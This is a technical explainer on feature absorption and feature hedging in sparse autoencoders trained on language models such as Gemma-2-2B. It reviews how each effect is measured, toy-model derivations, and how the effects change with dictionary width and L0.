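The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words that the probe classifies correctly. Suppose the probe classifies 1,000 S-words correctly, the main latents miss 150 of them, and 90 of those misses meet the conditions in the last step. The absorption rate is then 9%. The other 60 misses lower the latents' recall but don't count as absorption.

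The researchers chose these thresholds by inspecting examples, and they say any required lead between 0.5 and 3.0 would work just as well. The cosine threshold is much looser, since about one random direction in nine would pass it in a space of 2,304 dimensions. They describe it as a quick way to rule out irrelevant latents before the slower ablation step, so the evidence for absorption comes mostly from the ablation.

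They also think the rate is probably an underestimate, because it leaves out partial absorption, in which the main latent still fires weakly, and cases in which two or more latents share the absorbed direction and none clearly dominates.

The rate may also understate how often a latent fails on ordinary text, because it weights rare and common words equally. In the earlier example of 1,000 S-words, giving the ten most common words their own latents would affect only 1% of the S-words but 39% of all S-word occurrences.

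The method stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. By about layer 18, the model has copied the first letter from the word to the end of the prompt, where it produces its answer. Ablations at the word then have almost no effect on the answer, whether or not there is absorption. Chanin and colleagues believe that absorption continues in the later layers.

### Width, L0 and layer

In layers 0 to 17, absorption rates were higher in wider dictionaries and in those with a lower L0. The recall rule predicts the increase with width, because a wider dictionary has more latents for individual words. Rates showed no obvious pattern across layers but varied widely between letters.

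Editing the model's answers also worked better with dictionaries of 16,000 latents than with 65,000. The researchers turned off the latent for a word's first letter and set the latent for a different letter to its usual level, to see whether the model would answer with the new letter. The edit worked best in layers 7 to 9, where it often succeeded, but the averages combined words on which it worked completely with words on which it did nothing. Absorption could explain the failures, since turning off a latent that is already inactive has no effect.

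Because absorption also depends on L0, a fair test of width has to compare dictionaries with the same L0. Chanin and colleagues plotted absorption against L0 for both widths, which allows a rough comparison, but they don't report results for exactly matched pairs. For example, two dictionaries they used to illustrate the editing results at layer 7 had an L0 of 137 for the narrower one and 107 for the wider one. That difference could by itself make the wider dictionary absorb more.

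The researchers also trained their own dictionaries on the first eight layers of two other small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. They used the standard sparsity penalty for both models and also tried TopK on Llama. Absorption appeared in these dictionaries too, so it isn't specific to Gemma Scope or its training method, but the experiment didn't test how absorption changes with width.

### A graded score and a controlled test of width

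Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) compared widths more directly in *SAEBench*, a set of eight tests for sparse autoencoders. They also revised the absorption measure to include partial absorption and to work in every layer. Chanin is a co-author, so the work isn't fully independent of the original study.

The revised score replaces ablation with projection. Projecting a latent's contribution to the reconstruction onto the probe's direction gives the amount of "starts with S" that the latent supplies. Let $M$ be the total from the letter's main latents and $A$ the total from all other latents with a positive contribution. If $M$ is smaller than the projection of the model's own activation, the word's score is

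$$\frac{A}{A + M} .$$

Otherwise, the score is zero. The dictionary's overall score is the average over all the words that the probe classifies correctly.

The earlier toy experiment on partial absorption shows the difference between the two measures. When both features had a strength of 1, the parent latent supplied 0.22 of the parent's direction and the child latent about 0.78. The revised score for this input would be 0.78, but the original measure would not count it because the parent latent still fires.

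Projection still works after the model has moved first-letter information elsewhere, but it shows only that a latent writes along the probe's direction, not that the model uses what the latent writes. In *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026) used the projection score on all 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B to study how deleting some of the model's weights affects dictionaries. They kept the dictionaries fixed, so their study doesn't test the effect of width.

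The benchmark's published settings also require no minimum cosine similarity or contribution from an absorbing latent and allow any number of absorbing latents, so an unrelated latent that happens to overlap slightly with the probe adds to $A$. This should inflate the score more at a high L0, when more latents are active. Karvonen and colleagues found less absorption at a high L0, so chance overlap can't explain that result. Chance overlap is also unlikely to explain differences between widths at the same L0, because the number of active latents is the same.

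The comparison covered seven types of autoencoder trained on the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents. At each width, the autoencoders had the same six L0 targets, from 20 to 640, and were trained on the same data in the same order. TopK autoencoders meet an L0 target by design, while the types that rely on a penalty only come close.

Absorption increased with width in every type of autoencoder, though only slightly in Matryoshka autoencoders. This is better evidence for an effect of width than the Gemma Scope comparison, because L0 was approximately equal. However, every dictionary trained on 500 million tokens, so the wider ones had less data per latent, and some of the increase could come from less complete training.

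Karvonen and colleagues also tested Gemma Scope dictionaries with up to one million latents, on three layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Absorption was again worse in wider dictionaries in both models. The layers included layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, where the ablation method could not have measured absorption.

As dictionaries widened and absorption got worse, two better-known measures improved: reconstruction quality and automated interpretability scores. To produce an interpretability score, a language model writes a description of a latent and then uses it to predict which passages will activate the latent. Each test has four passages that activate the latent and ten random ones. If the "starts with S" latent failed to activate on "short", the score would be affected only if "short" happened to be in one of the random passages. Someone who relied on these two measures could conclude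 that a wider dictionary had better latents in general, even as its "starts with S" latent missed more words.

### If the probe is wrong

Both absorption measures use the probe as the reference and exclude any word on which it fails. A weak probe could therefore hide absorption on the words whose first letter is hardest to read from the activations.

A probe can also make absorption look more common than it is. Logistic regression uses any information that helps predict the label S, including the direction for the word "short". If variants of that word are in the training data, the probe's direction may include a little of the "short" direction. A latent that writes only "short" would then have a positive projection onto the probe, and the revised score could count it as absorbing the first letter.

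The original ablation test gives some protection against this kind of error because it also requires the latent to affect the model's answer, which projection alone does not test. For latent 1085, the second ablation makes the error unlikely. If the "short" direction itself were producing the answer S, most of the effect should have survived when the researchers removed 1.4% of the decoder direction's squared length.

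The language model must also represent spelling well for the probe to be a useful reference. On Pythia-160m, Karvonen and colleagues found substantially different patterns in several tests that use labelled concepts, including the one for absorption. They attribute this to the small model's weaker representations of those concepts and base their main conclusions on Gemma-2-2B.

### From letters to concept families

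First-letter features are especially prone to absorption because every word has exactly one first letter, so the hierarchy has no exceptions. Many other concepts have looser hierarchies, and the theory predicts weaker absorption for them.

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, extended the test to ten families of concepts, each with 4 to 16 members: weekdays, months, countries, US cities, numbers, colours, directions, seasons, languages and animals. They collected examples from ordinary text and trained a probe for each family on layer 7 of GPT-2 small.

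They report two measures. Mean absorption is a version of the graded score that counts at most three absorbing latents. Each must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.1 with the probe, and together they must supply at least 40% of the activation's projection. Full absorption is the share of cases in which the main latents are silent and a single other latent supplies at least 40% of the projection and has a cosine similarity of at least 0.025 with the probe.

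Absorption was more severe for the concept families than for letters. With 24,576 latents and an L0 of 120, mean absorption was 21.7% for letters and 52.7% for families in TopK dictionaries, and 25.3% and 55.2% in BatchTopK dictionaries. The TopK figure for families is imprecise, with a standard deviation of 18 points across three seeds. Still, these results suggest that absorption is not limited to spelling.

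This may be partly because the families are small. A dictionary can have a latent for each of the seven days of the week, which would leave little for a general "day of the week" latent to represent.

Dalili and Mahdavi's own account of these concepts suggests another reason, because they argue that some features occupy several dimensions instead of one direction. In Mistral-7B, a larger language model, the months form a ring, and moving an activation around the ring changes which month the model predicts. A latent for March might then be covering one part of a ring rather than absorbing a separate "month" direction, and the score would be high in either case.

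They also compared three widths at the same target values of L0. The table gives full absorption on the first-letter task:

| Autoencoder | Latents | L0 = 60 | L0 = 120 | L0 = 240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 12,288 | 17.0% | 14.5% | 11.1% |
| TopK | 24,576 | 22.0% | 22.8% | 17.8% |
| TopK | 49,152 | 25.5% | 17.9% | 16.0% |
| BatchTopK | 12,288 | 20.7% | 28.8% | 32.6% |
| BatchTopK | 24,576 | 14.8% | 21.4% | 28.1% |
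| BatchTopK | 49,152 | 19.0% | 16.7% | 33.6% |

The TopK results partly agree with those from Gemma. At each L0, the widest dictionary has more absorption than the narrowest, but absorption increases steadily with width only at an L0 of 60. BatchTopK shows no consistent effect of width, and its absorption mostly increases with L0, the opposite of what the Gemma studies found. Mean absorption also tends to increase with L0, for both letters and families. Matryoshka autoencoders, which did best on absorption in SAEBench, have the highest mean first-letter absorption of the three standard types in six of the nine settings.

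Model size may explain some of the disagreement, since GPT-2 small is close in size to Pythia-160m, where the SAEBench results also differed from those on Gemma-2-2B. The narrower range of widths (fourfold, compared with sixteenfold in the main SAEBench experiment) and the more restrictive settings for mean absorption may also contribute. For now, the evidence that absorption increases with width is strong for the Gemma-2 models but mixed for GPT-2 small.

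Dalili and Mahdavi's own results show the effect of the settings. In the TopK dictionary with 24,576 latents and an L0 of 60, full absorption on letters was 22.0%, but mean absorption was only 11.6%. Mean absorption should be at least as high, because it includes partial cases and gives every fully absorbed word a score of 1. It was probably lower because many absorbing latents had a cosine similarity between 0.025 and 0.1, which is enough to count toward full absorption but not toward the mean. Chanin and colleagues found that absorbing latents in Gemma-2-2B mostly had similarities between 0.05 and 0.15, so a threshold of 0.1 would exclude many of them.

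Dalili and Mahdavi also measured first-letter absorption in a published Mistral-7B dictionary with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 285. Mean absorption was 66.1% and full absorption was 17.0%, so much of the absorption seems to be partial. A test that only checked whether the main latents were active would miss partial absorption, because those latents still fire but supply only some of the letter's direction.

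## How hedging arises from reconstruction error

Absorption requires separate latents for the parent and child features. If the dictionary is too narrow to have both, hedging occurs instead, and the parent's latent takes on part of the child's direction. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin et al.) shows that hedging can result from any correlation between two features, even if they don't form a hierarchy.

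### One latent and two features

The simplest setting has one latent and two features, with directions $f_1$ and $f_2$ at right angles to each other in a 50-dimensional space. Each feature has strength 1 when present, and $f_1$ occurs on 25% of inputs. Ideally, the latent would track $f_1$ and ignore $f_2$. The researchers trained single-latent autoencoders on four versions of this data, which differ in how often $f_2$ occurs with and without $f_1$:

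| Relationship | $f_2$ when $f_1$ is present | $f_2$ when $f_1$ is absent | Share of $f_2$ in the latent | Does a stronger sparsity penalty help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | None | Not needed |
| Hierarchical | 20% | 0% | Positive | No |
| Positively correlated | 20% | 10% | Positive | Yes, if strong enough |
| Anti-correlated | 10% | 20% | Negative | No |

When the features were independent, the latent matched $f_1$ exactly, but $f_2$ appeared in the decoder bias, the constant vector that the autoencoder adds to every reconstruction. The bias should have been zero, because the artificial activations had no constant part, but it was $0.2 f_2$, where 0.2 is the frequency of $f_2$. This bias reduces the average squared error from 0.20 to 0.16. With a bias of zero, the error is 1 on the 20% of inputs that contain $f_2$ and 0 on the rest. With a bias of $0.2 f_2$, it is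 0.64 on those inputs and 0.04 on the rest. Chanin and colleagues suggest thinking of the bias as a feature that is always on, which makes every other feature its child.

In the hierarchical case, the latent included $f_2$ at about a quarter of the strength of $f_1$ in both the encoder and the decoder. The features have the same frequencies (25% and 5%) as the parent and child in the absorption experiment, and only the number of latents has changed.

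A least-squares argument explains the sign of the mixing in all four cases. Suppose the latent fires with the same activation whenever $f_1$ is present and never otherwise. The autoencoder then has only two possible reconstructions, one for when the latent is on and one for when it is off, and squared error is lowest when each equals the average of the inputs it has to cover. With the latent off, that average is $P(f_2 \mid \text{not } f_1)\, f_2$, and the bias has to supply it. With the latent on, the average is $f_1 + P(f_2 \mid f_1)\, f_2$. The decoder direction supplies the difference:

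$$f_1 + \big[P(f_2 \mid f_1) - P(f_2 \mid \text{not } f_1)\big]\, f_2 .$$

The bracketed term is 0 for independent features, 0.2 for the hierarchy, 0.1 for positive correlation and −0.1 for anti-correlation. In the hierarchy, the trained latent's share of $f_2$ was slightly above 0.2, which is possible because a real latent's activation can vary with the input.

### When a sparsity penalty helps

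The sparsity penalty removed the mixing only for positively correlated features. The latent was a blend of $f_1$ and $f_2$ at a penalty coefficient of 0.001 but matched $f_1$ at 0.1. Chanin and colleagues explain that a positive share of $f_2$ in the encoder makes the latent fire when $f_2$ occurs without $f_1$, which happens on 7.5% of inputs. If the latent fired on all of these, its precision as a detector of $f_1$ would be only 77%. Each extra firing adds to the penalty, so when the penalty is strong enough, the blend no longer minimizes the loss.

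In a hierarchy, $f_2$ never occurs without $f_1$, so the blended latent fires on the same inputs as a clean one, and there are no extra firings to penalize. In the anti-correlated case, the share of $f_2$ is negative, which lowers the latent's activation when both features are present and also adds no firings.

The least-squares rule does not fully explain why the stronger penalty gives a clean result. Under that rule, even a latent that fires only on $f_1$ should have about 0.1 of $f_2$ in its decoder, because $f_2$ is still more common when the latent is on. The penalty's success in this toy model may therefore depend on more than how often the latent fires, and the researchers claim it only for cases where the correlation is weak enough.

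### The loss for a parent and child

To show that reconstruction error causes hedging, Chanin and colleagues calculated the loss for every blend of a parent feature and a child feature. In their example, the parent occurs alone on 30% of inputs and with the child on 10%, so the activations are $f_1$, $f_1 + f_2$, or zero. The autoencoder has tied weights and one latent, with unit direction $l$.

The calculation is short enough to do by hand. Let $\theta$ be the angle between $l$ and $f_1$:

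$$l = \cos\theta\, f_1 + \sin\theta\, f_2 .$$

The latent's activation on an input $x$ is $l \cdot x$, and the reconstruction is $(l \cdot x)\, l$. The squared error is the squared length of $x$ minus $(l \cdot x)^2$. When the parent occurs alone, this is $1 - \cos^2\theta = \sin^2\theta$. When both features occur, it is $2 - (\cos\theta + \sin\theta)^2 = 1 - \sin 2\theta$. The average error is therefore

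$$L(\theta) = 0.3 \sin^2\theta + 0.1\,(1 - \sin 2\theta) .$$

At $\theta = 0$, the latent matches the parent, and the error is 0.100. All of it comes from inputs with the child, whose direction is missing from the reconstruction. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$0.3 \sin 2\theta = 0.2 \cos 2\theta, \qquad \tan 2\theta = \tfrac{2}{3} .$$

The average error is lowest at an angle of about 17 degrees, where the latent is roughly $0.96 f_1 + 0.29 f_2$. It is 0.070 there, 30% less than for the correct latent. The error on inputs with only the parent rises from 0 to 0.084, but the error on inputs with both features falls from 1 to 0.445.

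For small angles, mixing adds about $0.3\theta^2$ to the reconstruction error and removes about $0.2\theta$. The reduction is larger when the angle is small enough, so the correct latent cannot be the optimum. More generally, if the parent occurs alone with probability $p_{10}$ and with the child with probability $p_{11}$, the optimum satisfies $\tan 2\theta = 2p_{11}/p_{10}$, which is zero only if the child never occurs. With the frequencies from the trained hierarchical example (20% and 5%), the formula gives $f_2$ a share 0.24 times that of $f_1$, close to the quarter that Chanin and colleagues observed.

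They also reversed the frequencies, so that the parent occurs alone on 10% of inputs and with the child on 30%. The optimum is then about $0.76 f_1 + 0.65 f_2$. This latent is close to an equal blend of the two features, so someone inspecting it would have little reason to label it as the parent.

This result depends on squaring the error. If the loss were the length of the error instead of its square, the correct latent in the original example would have a lower average loss (0.100) than the blend (0.154). Squared error penalises one large miss more than several small ones, so it favours a latent that is slightly wrong on every input over one that is exactly right on most and badly wrong on a few.

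### The leading direction of the data

The blend has a familiar interpretation. The average squared projection of the data onto a direction $l$ is $l^\top M l$, where $M = E[xx^\top]$ is the second-moment matrix. In the example, with $f_1$ and $f_2$ as axes,

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.4 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix} .$$

The diagonal entries of $M$ are the frequencies of the two features, and the off-diagonal entry is how often they occur together. Minimising squared error means maximising $l^\top M l$, so the optimal direction $l$ is the leading eigenvector of $M$. Its eigenvalue is about 0.430. The diagonal entries sum to 0.5, so the remaining error is $0.5 - 0.430 = 0.070$, as before. The eigenvector would point along $f_1$ only if the off-diagonal entry were zero.

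This is an instance of a general result. *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA* (Conde Mendes, Bardone and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for any data distribution, the direction of the best one-unit linear autoencoder with tied weights is the leading eigenvector of $E[xx^\top]$. The result applies to the parent-and-child example even though that autoencoder has a ReLU, because every projection onto the blend is zero or positive and the ReLU leaves such values unchanged.

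For other data, the ReLU can matter. The same paper studies artificial data with two hidden directions that are statistically dependent but uncorrelated. A linear autoencoder finds only one of them, while a single nonlinear unit can overlap with both. The data are dense and noisy rather than sparse sums of features, so the result does not transfer directly, but it suggests that a latent may sometimes mix features even when they are uncorrelated. The nonlinear unit captured more of the hidden structure than the linear autoencoder but had higher reconstruction error on held-out data, which is another case where reconstruction error is a poor guide to what an autoencoder has learned.

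The second-moment matrix also helps explain why the sparsity penalty has so little effect in a hierarchy. The penalty is proportional to the latent's average activation, $0.4\cos\theta + 0.1\sin\theta$, which is 0.400 for the correct latent and 0.412 for the blend. With a coefficient of 0.1, the larger of the two that Chanin and colleagues tried, the blend raises the penalty by about 0.001 and lowers the squared error by 0.030. The average activation is also nearly flat around the optimum, so adding the penalty shifts the best angle by less than 0.2 degrees, towards more mixing. The minimum does not visibly move on the loss curves that Chanin and colleagues plotted.

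### Many features and too few latents

A similar problem arises in a dictionary with thousands of latents whenever the language model has more features than the dictionary has latents. Each feature $g$ without a latent adds to the reconstruction error, and training can reduce that error by adding a little of $g$'s direction to every latent whose firing helps to predict $g$. The amount added to each latent is a regression coefficient, as in the two-feature case, but it measures only what that latent predicts about $g$ beyond what the other latents already predict.

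With several latents, squared error alone doesn't determine the individual directions. Plaut (2018), in *From Principal Subspaces to Principal Components with Linear Autoencoders*, notes that a linear autoencoder finds the subspace spanned by the leading principal components (the directions of greatest variance) but not the components themselves. In a sparse autoencoder, sparsity helps select directions within the subspace. But if features that have latents correlate with features that don't, the subspace that minimises squared error tilts towards the features without latents, so no set of directions within it can exactly recover the features that have them.

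Even small correlations can add up. Suppose a latent's decoder direction is $f_1$ plus 0.02 of each of 1,000 missing features, all at right angles to one another. Each component is too small to notice, but together they have a length of $0.02 \times \sqrt{1000} \approx 0.63$, which lowers the latent's cosine similarity with $f_1$ to 0.85.

Chanin and colleagues expect hedging to be normal in dictionaries trained on language models. They argue that such dictionaries are almost certainly too narrow to represent every feature, since even extremely wide ones seem to miss some, and that nearly every feature should correlate with others. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which generates artificial activations for testing autoencoders, also includes correlated features, because concepts that occur together in text tend to be active together in the network.

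Negative correlations are probably even more common, because most topics exclude most others. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) gives the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a negative amount of "Harry Potter". A reader learns nothing about French poetry from this component, and steering the model by adding the latent's direction to an activation would also subtract "Harry Potter" from that activation.

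In one experiment, a narrow dictionary had 25 latents for 50 artificial features with random correlations. The 25 most common features should get the latents, since that leaves the smallest error. An average of 7.6 of these features were present on each input, and the latents were cleanest when L0 was near that number. Even then, they included components of the rarer features, so choosing the right sparsity did not make up for having too few latents.

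### Enough latents, but too few active

If a lack of latents causes hedging, adding latents should remove it. Chanin and colleagues repeated the positively correlated and anti-correlated experiments with two latents instead of one. In both cases the autoencoder recovered $f_1$ and $f_2$ perfectly, even with the weak penalty that had allowed hedging before, so correlation alone did not cause hedging when each feature had a latent.

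A hierarchy doesn't have this way out, because a second latent removes the reason for hedging but makes absorption possible.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also found that a dictionary with enough latents still mixes correlated features if too few latents can be active at once, even when the features have no hierarchy. In one experiment, five features each occurred on 40% of inputs, so an average of two were present, and the first correlated positively with the other four. A five-latent BatchTopK autoencoder with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. The researchers then lowered L0 to 1.8 and started training from the correct dictionary. The latents for the other four features each gained a positive component of the first feature, but did not mix with one another. When the correlation was negative, the components were negative, and without any correlation there was no mixing.

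Squared error again explains the result. In a larger test with 50 latents for 50 features, an average of 11 features were present on each input, but L0 was only 5. The trained dictionary had a lower squared error (2.73) than the correct dictionary had under the same limit (4.88). Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard this as a version of hedging caused by too few active latents rather than too few latents in total. They also prove that, when L0 is below the average number of features present, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the squared error.

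The proof for two features fixes one latent at $f_2$, varies the other between $f_1$ and $f_2$, and allows one active latent per input. In its numerical example, $f_1$ occurs alone on 40% of inputs, both features occur together on 40%, and $f_2$ never (or almost never) occurs alone. The correct dictionary has an average error of 0.4, and mixing some of $f_2$ into the $f_1$ latent lowers it. But this example is a hierarchy, and if both latents can vary, a better dictionary has one latent for $f_1$ and the other for $f_1 + f_2$. It reconstructs every input exactly with a single active latent. This is the absorbing dictionary, so the example doesn't show that mixing is the best solution for a hierarchy.

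In the single-latent toy model, a stronger sparsity penalty removed the mixing of positively correlated features by preventing extra firings. But in a dictionary with enough latents, pushing L0 too low introduces this mixing, so more sparsity does not always reduce hedging.

### Absorption and hedging compared

The parent and child with frequencies of 25% and 5% show both errors. With one latent, the optimum is about $0.97 f_1 + 0.23 f_2$. Its activation rises from 0.97 when the parent occurs alone to 1.20 when the child is also present, whereas under complete absorption the parent latent's activation falls from 1 to 0. The table compares the two errors more generally, drawing mainly on the comparison by Chanin and colleagues:

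| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Sparsity penalty, or a limit on active latents | Squared reconstruction error |
| Relationship between the features | Hierarchy | Any correlation, positive or negative |
| Latents available | One for each feature | One feature has no latent |
| Parent latent's encoder | Contains a negative amount of the child | Contains a positive amount of the child |
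| Parent latent's decoder | Matches the parent | Contains a positive amount of the child |
| Expected effect of a wider dictionary | More absorption | Less hedging |

The last two rows, on the parent latent, describe a hierarchy. Absorption and hedging have opposite signs in the parent's encoder, which later makes it possible to balance one error against the other. For anti-correlated features, hedging puts a negative amount of the missing feature into both the encoder and the decoder.

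Measuring recall would reveal absorption but not this kind of hedging. In a strict hierarchy, a hedged parent latent fires on every occurrence of the parent and nowhere else, so its precision and recall are both perfect. But its direction is wrong, and it activates too strongly whenever the child is present. Comparing the encoder with the decoder doesn't reveal this error either. Zhang and colleagues relied on that comparison because they describe hedging as a mismatch between the two, so results about "hedging" from different papers may concern different errors.

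Changes in the decoder are a better test. If existing latents are hedging, adding a latent for the missing feature should remove that feature's direction from their decoders, whereas absorption leaves the parent's decoder unchanged. The measure of hedging in language models relies on this difference.

When a wider dictionary gives a child feature its own latent, the error for that parent-child pair changes from hedging to absorption. This happens one pair at a time, so a parent with many children can have both errors at once. If "short" has a latent but a rare S-word does not, the "starts with S" latent can fail to fire on "short" while its decoder still contains a small component of the rare word's feature.

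## Measuring hedging in language models as dictionaries widen

No one has a list of a language model's true features, so Chanin and colleagues tested for hedging by adding latents to trained dictionaries and continuing to train them. If an old latent had mixed in a feature that a new latent learns, the added training should remove that feature from the old latent. They therefore measured how far the old decoder directions moved along the new ones. They found much less movement in wider dictionaries, but some at every width.

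### Hedging degree

In the toy hierarchy with frequencies of 25% and 5%, for example, the hedged parent latent contained 0.23 of the child's direction. The parent latent should lose all of that component once the child has its own latent.

In a real dictionary, decoder directions also change simply because training continues. To allow for this, the researchers train two copies of the dictionary on the same additional tokens. One copy has $N$ new latents, which start as random directions, and the control copy has none. Let $d_i$ be the decoder direction of old latent $i$ in the control and $d_i'$ its direction in the extended copy, both scaled to length 1. The difference is $\delta_i = d_i' - d_i$, and the hedging degree is

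$$h = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \Big( \lVert P_{\text{new}}\,\delta_i \rVert - \lVert P_{\text{rand}}\,\delta_i \rVert \Big) ,$$

where $L$ is the number of old latents. $P_{\text{new}}$ projects onto the subspace spanned by the new latents' decoder directions, and $P_{\text{rand}}$ projects onto a subspace spanned by $N$ random directions. Subtracting the second length removes the overlap expected by chance.

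Chance overlap can be substantial. In a space of $d$ dimensions, $N$ random directions span a subspace that captures about $N/d$ of a vector's squared length. With 64 new latents in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, that is 1/36 of the squared length, or 1/6 of the length. If an old latent's direction changed by 0.12 and the whole change lay in the new latents' subspace, chance overlap would account for 1/6 of the change, or 0.02, and the latent would contribute $0.12 - 0.02 = 0.10$ to the average.

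The projections have no sign, so an old latent that gains some of a new latent's direction counts the same as one that loses it. The measure can therefore pick up hedging between anti-correlated features, where the old latent contains a negative component of the missing feature and should lose that negative component. But we can't tell from a positive hedging degree whether the old latents moved in the direction the theory predicts.

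### Results by width, layer and L0

The researchers trained dictionaries with 128 to 65,536 latents, mostly on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, and checked the results on Llama 3.2 1B. They first trained each dictionary on 250 million tokens of the Pile, a large public collection of text. They then added 64 latents to one copy of the dictionary, left another copy unchanged, and trained both on another 250 million tokens. They tested BatchTopK autoencoders and autoencoders with the standard sparsity penalty.

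Hedging degree fell steeply as dictionaries widened. It was especially high in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer, and it did not reach zero in any dictionary, even at 65,536 latents.

Neither the layer nor L0, which ranged from about 5 to 200, made a large difference to hedging degree. Very low L0 seemed to increase it in BatchTopK dictionaries, but this effect was minor compared with that of width.

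BatchTopK dictionaries appeared to hedge more than those with a sparsity penalty. Chanin and colleagues suggest that the penalty reduces hedging between positively correlated features, as it did in their toy model. The penalty didn't help with hierarchies or negative correlations in that model, so their explanation works only if positive correlations cause much of the hedging in language models, which the experiment doesn't test.

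The two types were also trained with different settings. The BatchTopK dictionaries had an L0 of 25 by default, compared with around 50 for the others, and a learning rate about four times as high. A higher learning rate could make the extended copy drift further from its control, which might increase the hedging degree even if there were no more hedging.

Chanin and colleagues measured hedging degree in dictionaries of up to 65,536 latents and models of up to two billion parameters. They stopped there because each measurement requires further training of two copies of the dictionary, which takes a lot of compute. As of October 2026, there appear to be no published measurements for wider dictionaries or larger models. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) used dictionaries with 262,000 latents for the much larger Gemma-3-27B, but as a check on a different question.

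### How much of the decline is due to the measure

Hedging degree may decline with width partly because it is an average over all the old latents, including those unrelated to the new ones. Adding 64 latents enlarges a dictionary of 128 by half, but a dictionary of 65,536 by only 0.1%. If each new latent removed its feature's direction from ten old latents, the 64 new latents could affect every old latent in the narrowest dictionary, but at most 640 in the widest, or about 1%. Hedging degree would then be about a hundred times lower in the widest dictionary, even if every affected latent changed by the same amount.

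There are also reasons to expect hedging to actually decline as dictionaries widen. Common features tend to get latents first, so the features a wide dictionary still lacks are mostly rare. In the toy hierarchy, the child's share in the parent latent was roughly the fraction of the parent's occurrences that included the child, so a rare child contributes little.

However, there may be very many rare features, and 64 new latents can account for only 64 of them. In the earlier example, a latent contained 0.02 of each of 1,000 missing features, with a combined length of 0.63. Giving 64 of those features their own latents would remove components with a combined length of only $0.02 \times \sqrt{64} = 0.16$. Hedging degree would be low even though most of the mixing would remain.

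Increasing the number of new latents in proportion to width would make the comparison fairer, but this fails once the new latents span all 2,304 dimensions. The same number of random directions then spans them too, so both projections contain the whole of every change, and hedging degree is zero however much the existing latents changed. In a BatchTopK dictionary with 8,192 latents, hedging degree rose with the number of new latents until there were about 250. The researchers chose 64 because it was small relative to the activation space but large enough to average out differences between individual latents. Because the result depends on this choice, a hedging degree is meaningful only when compared with others that use the same number of new latents. When comparing widths, it would help to know how far the most affected latents moved as well as the average.

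The baseline of random directions is also lenient. Activations in a language model vary much more along some directions than others, and both the new latents and the changes in the old ones probably align more with those directions. The new latents and the changes could therefore overlap more than random directions do, even if the old latents had never mixed in the new latents' features. Chanin and colleagues treat any hedging degree above zero as hedging beyond what noise would produce. But at large widths, where the hedging degree is low, this overlap could account for some or all of it. A stricter baseline would use the decoder directions of 64 existing latents picked at random.

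### A new latent for stylesheet links

Chanin and colleagues also tested the effect of adding a single latent to a dictionary. They trained a dictionary of 8,192 latents with a standard sparsity penalty, again on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with and without the extra latent. The new latent, numbered 8192 because numbering starts at zero, learned to fire on links in HTML code to CSS stylesheets, the files that control a web page's appearance.

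The researchers then looked for the old latent that had lost the most of the new latent's direction. This was latent 3094, which responds to "rel", an HTML attribute that specifies how a linked file relates to the page. The attribute is most often used for stylesheets but also appears in links to other files, so a "rel" feature would be the parent of a feature for stylesheet links. The theory predicts that the parent's latent will lose some of the child's direction when the child gets its own latent.

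This test, unlike hedging degree, accounts for the sign of the change, and the result has the predicted sign. The two latents are also clearly related, although the procedure did not compare their meanings. But this is a single example, and the researchers interpreted the pair after selecting the largest loss among 8,192 latents. A stronger test would add many latents and count how often the old latent with the largest loss represents a parent or another correlated feature.

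### Other reasons for decoder directions to change

According to Chanin and colleagues, any change in the old latents' decoder directions must be due to hedging, because absorption changes the parent latent's encoder but not its decoder. This holds when the old latent represents the parent and the new one represents the child, but a new latent can also represent the parent.

Suppose a dictionary has latents for "short", "small" and other words that start with S, but none for "starts with S". Each word's decoder direction includes the first-letter direction, because the two features always occur together. This fits the definition of hedging, since the word latents have mixed in a correlated feature that has no latent. If training now adds a "starts with S" latent, the sparsity penalty favours keeping the word latents as they are, because representing both features with one latent is penalised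 less than using two. Their decoder directions don't move, so they contribute nothing to hedging degree, although the mixing remains and now counts as absorption.

If the strength of the parent feature varies, the word latents do change. In the toy experiment on partial absorption, the child latent wrote only about 0.78 of the parent's direction because the parent latent could supply the rest. If a child latent had written the parent's direction in full before the parent latent was added, its component along that direction would fall by about 0.09, with the child latent rescaled to length 1 before and after. Hedging degree would count this drop, but most of the mixing would remain. The measure therefore reflects only the mixing that the new latents remove, which may be a small part of the total.

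Absorption can also reduce the measured value by changing the direction of the new latents. In the toy hierarchy, the parent latent loses 0.23 of $f_2$ when the child gets a latent. But the child's latent absorbs the parent feature, so its decoder direction lies halfway between $f_1$ and $f_2$, and the projection of the parent latent's change onto that direction is only 0.14.

A decoder direction can also move when there are no separate features to mix, as in Dalili and Mahdavi's example of months arranged in a ring. Suppose the months are 30 degrees apart on a circle, and one latent covers March, April and May by pointing at April. If a new latent takes over May, the old one moves to point midway between March and April. Its component along the new latent's direction falls by 0.16, which hedging degree counts as hedging. But here the dictionary has only divided a continuous range more finely,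 which is closer to feature splitting. The same could be true of the stylesheet example if the model represents uses of "rel" as a range of related contexts.

### Mixing caused by the wrong L0

Like width, L0 can lead a dictionary to mix correlated features. This happens when L0 is too low, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that an L0 that is too high also causes errors. In their test with 50 latents for 50 features, the dictionary recovered every feature at an L0 of 11, the average number of features present. At 18, some latents were mixtures but many were still correct, while at 5 every latent was affected.

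Hedging degree would largely fail to detect this kind of mixing. If L0 is too low, adding latents without raising L0 still leaves too few latents active, so training doesn't push the old latents to mix features less. The weak relationship between L0 and hedging degree is therefore poor evidence that L0 matters little.

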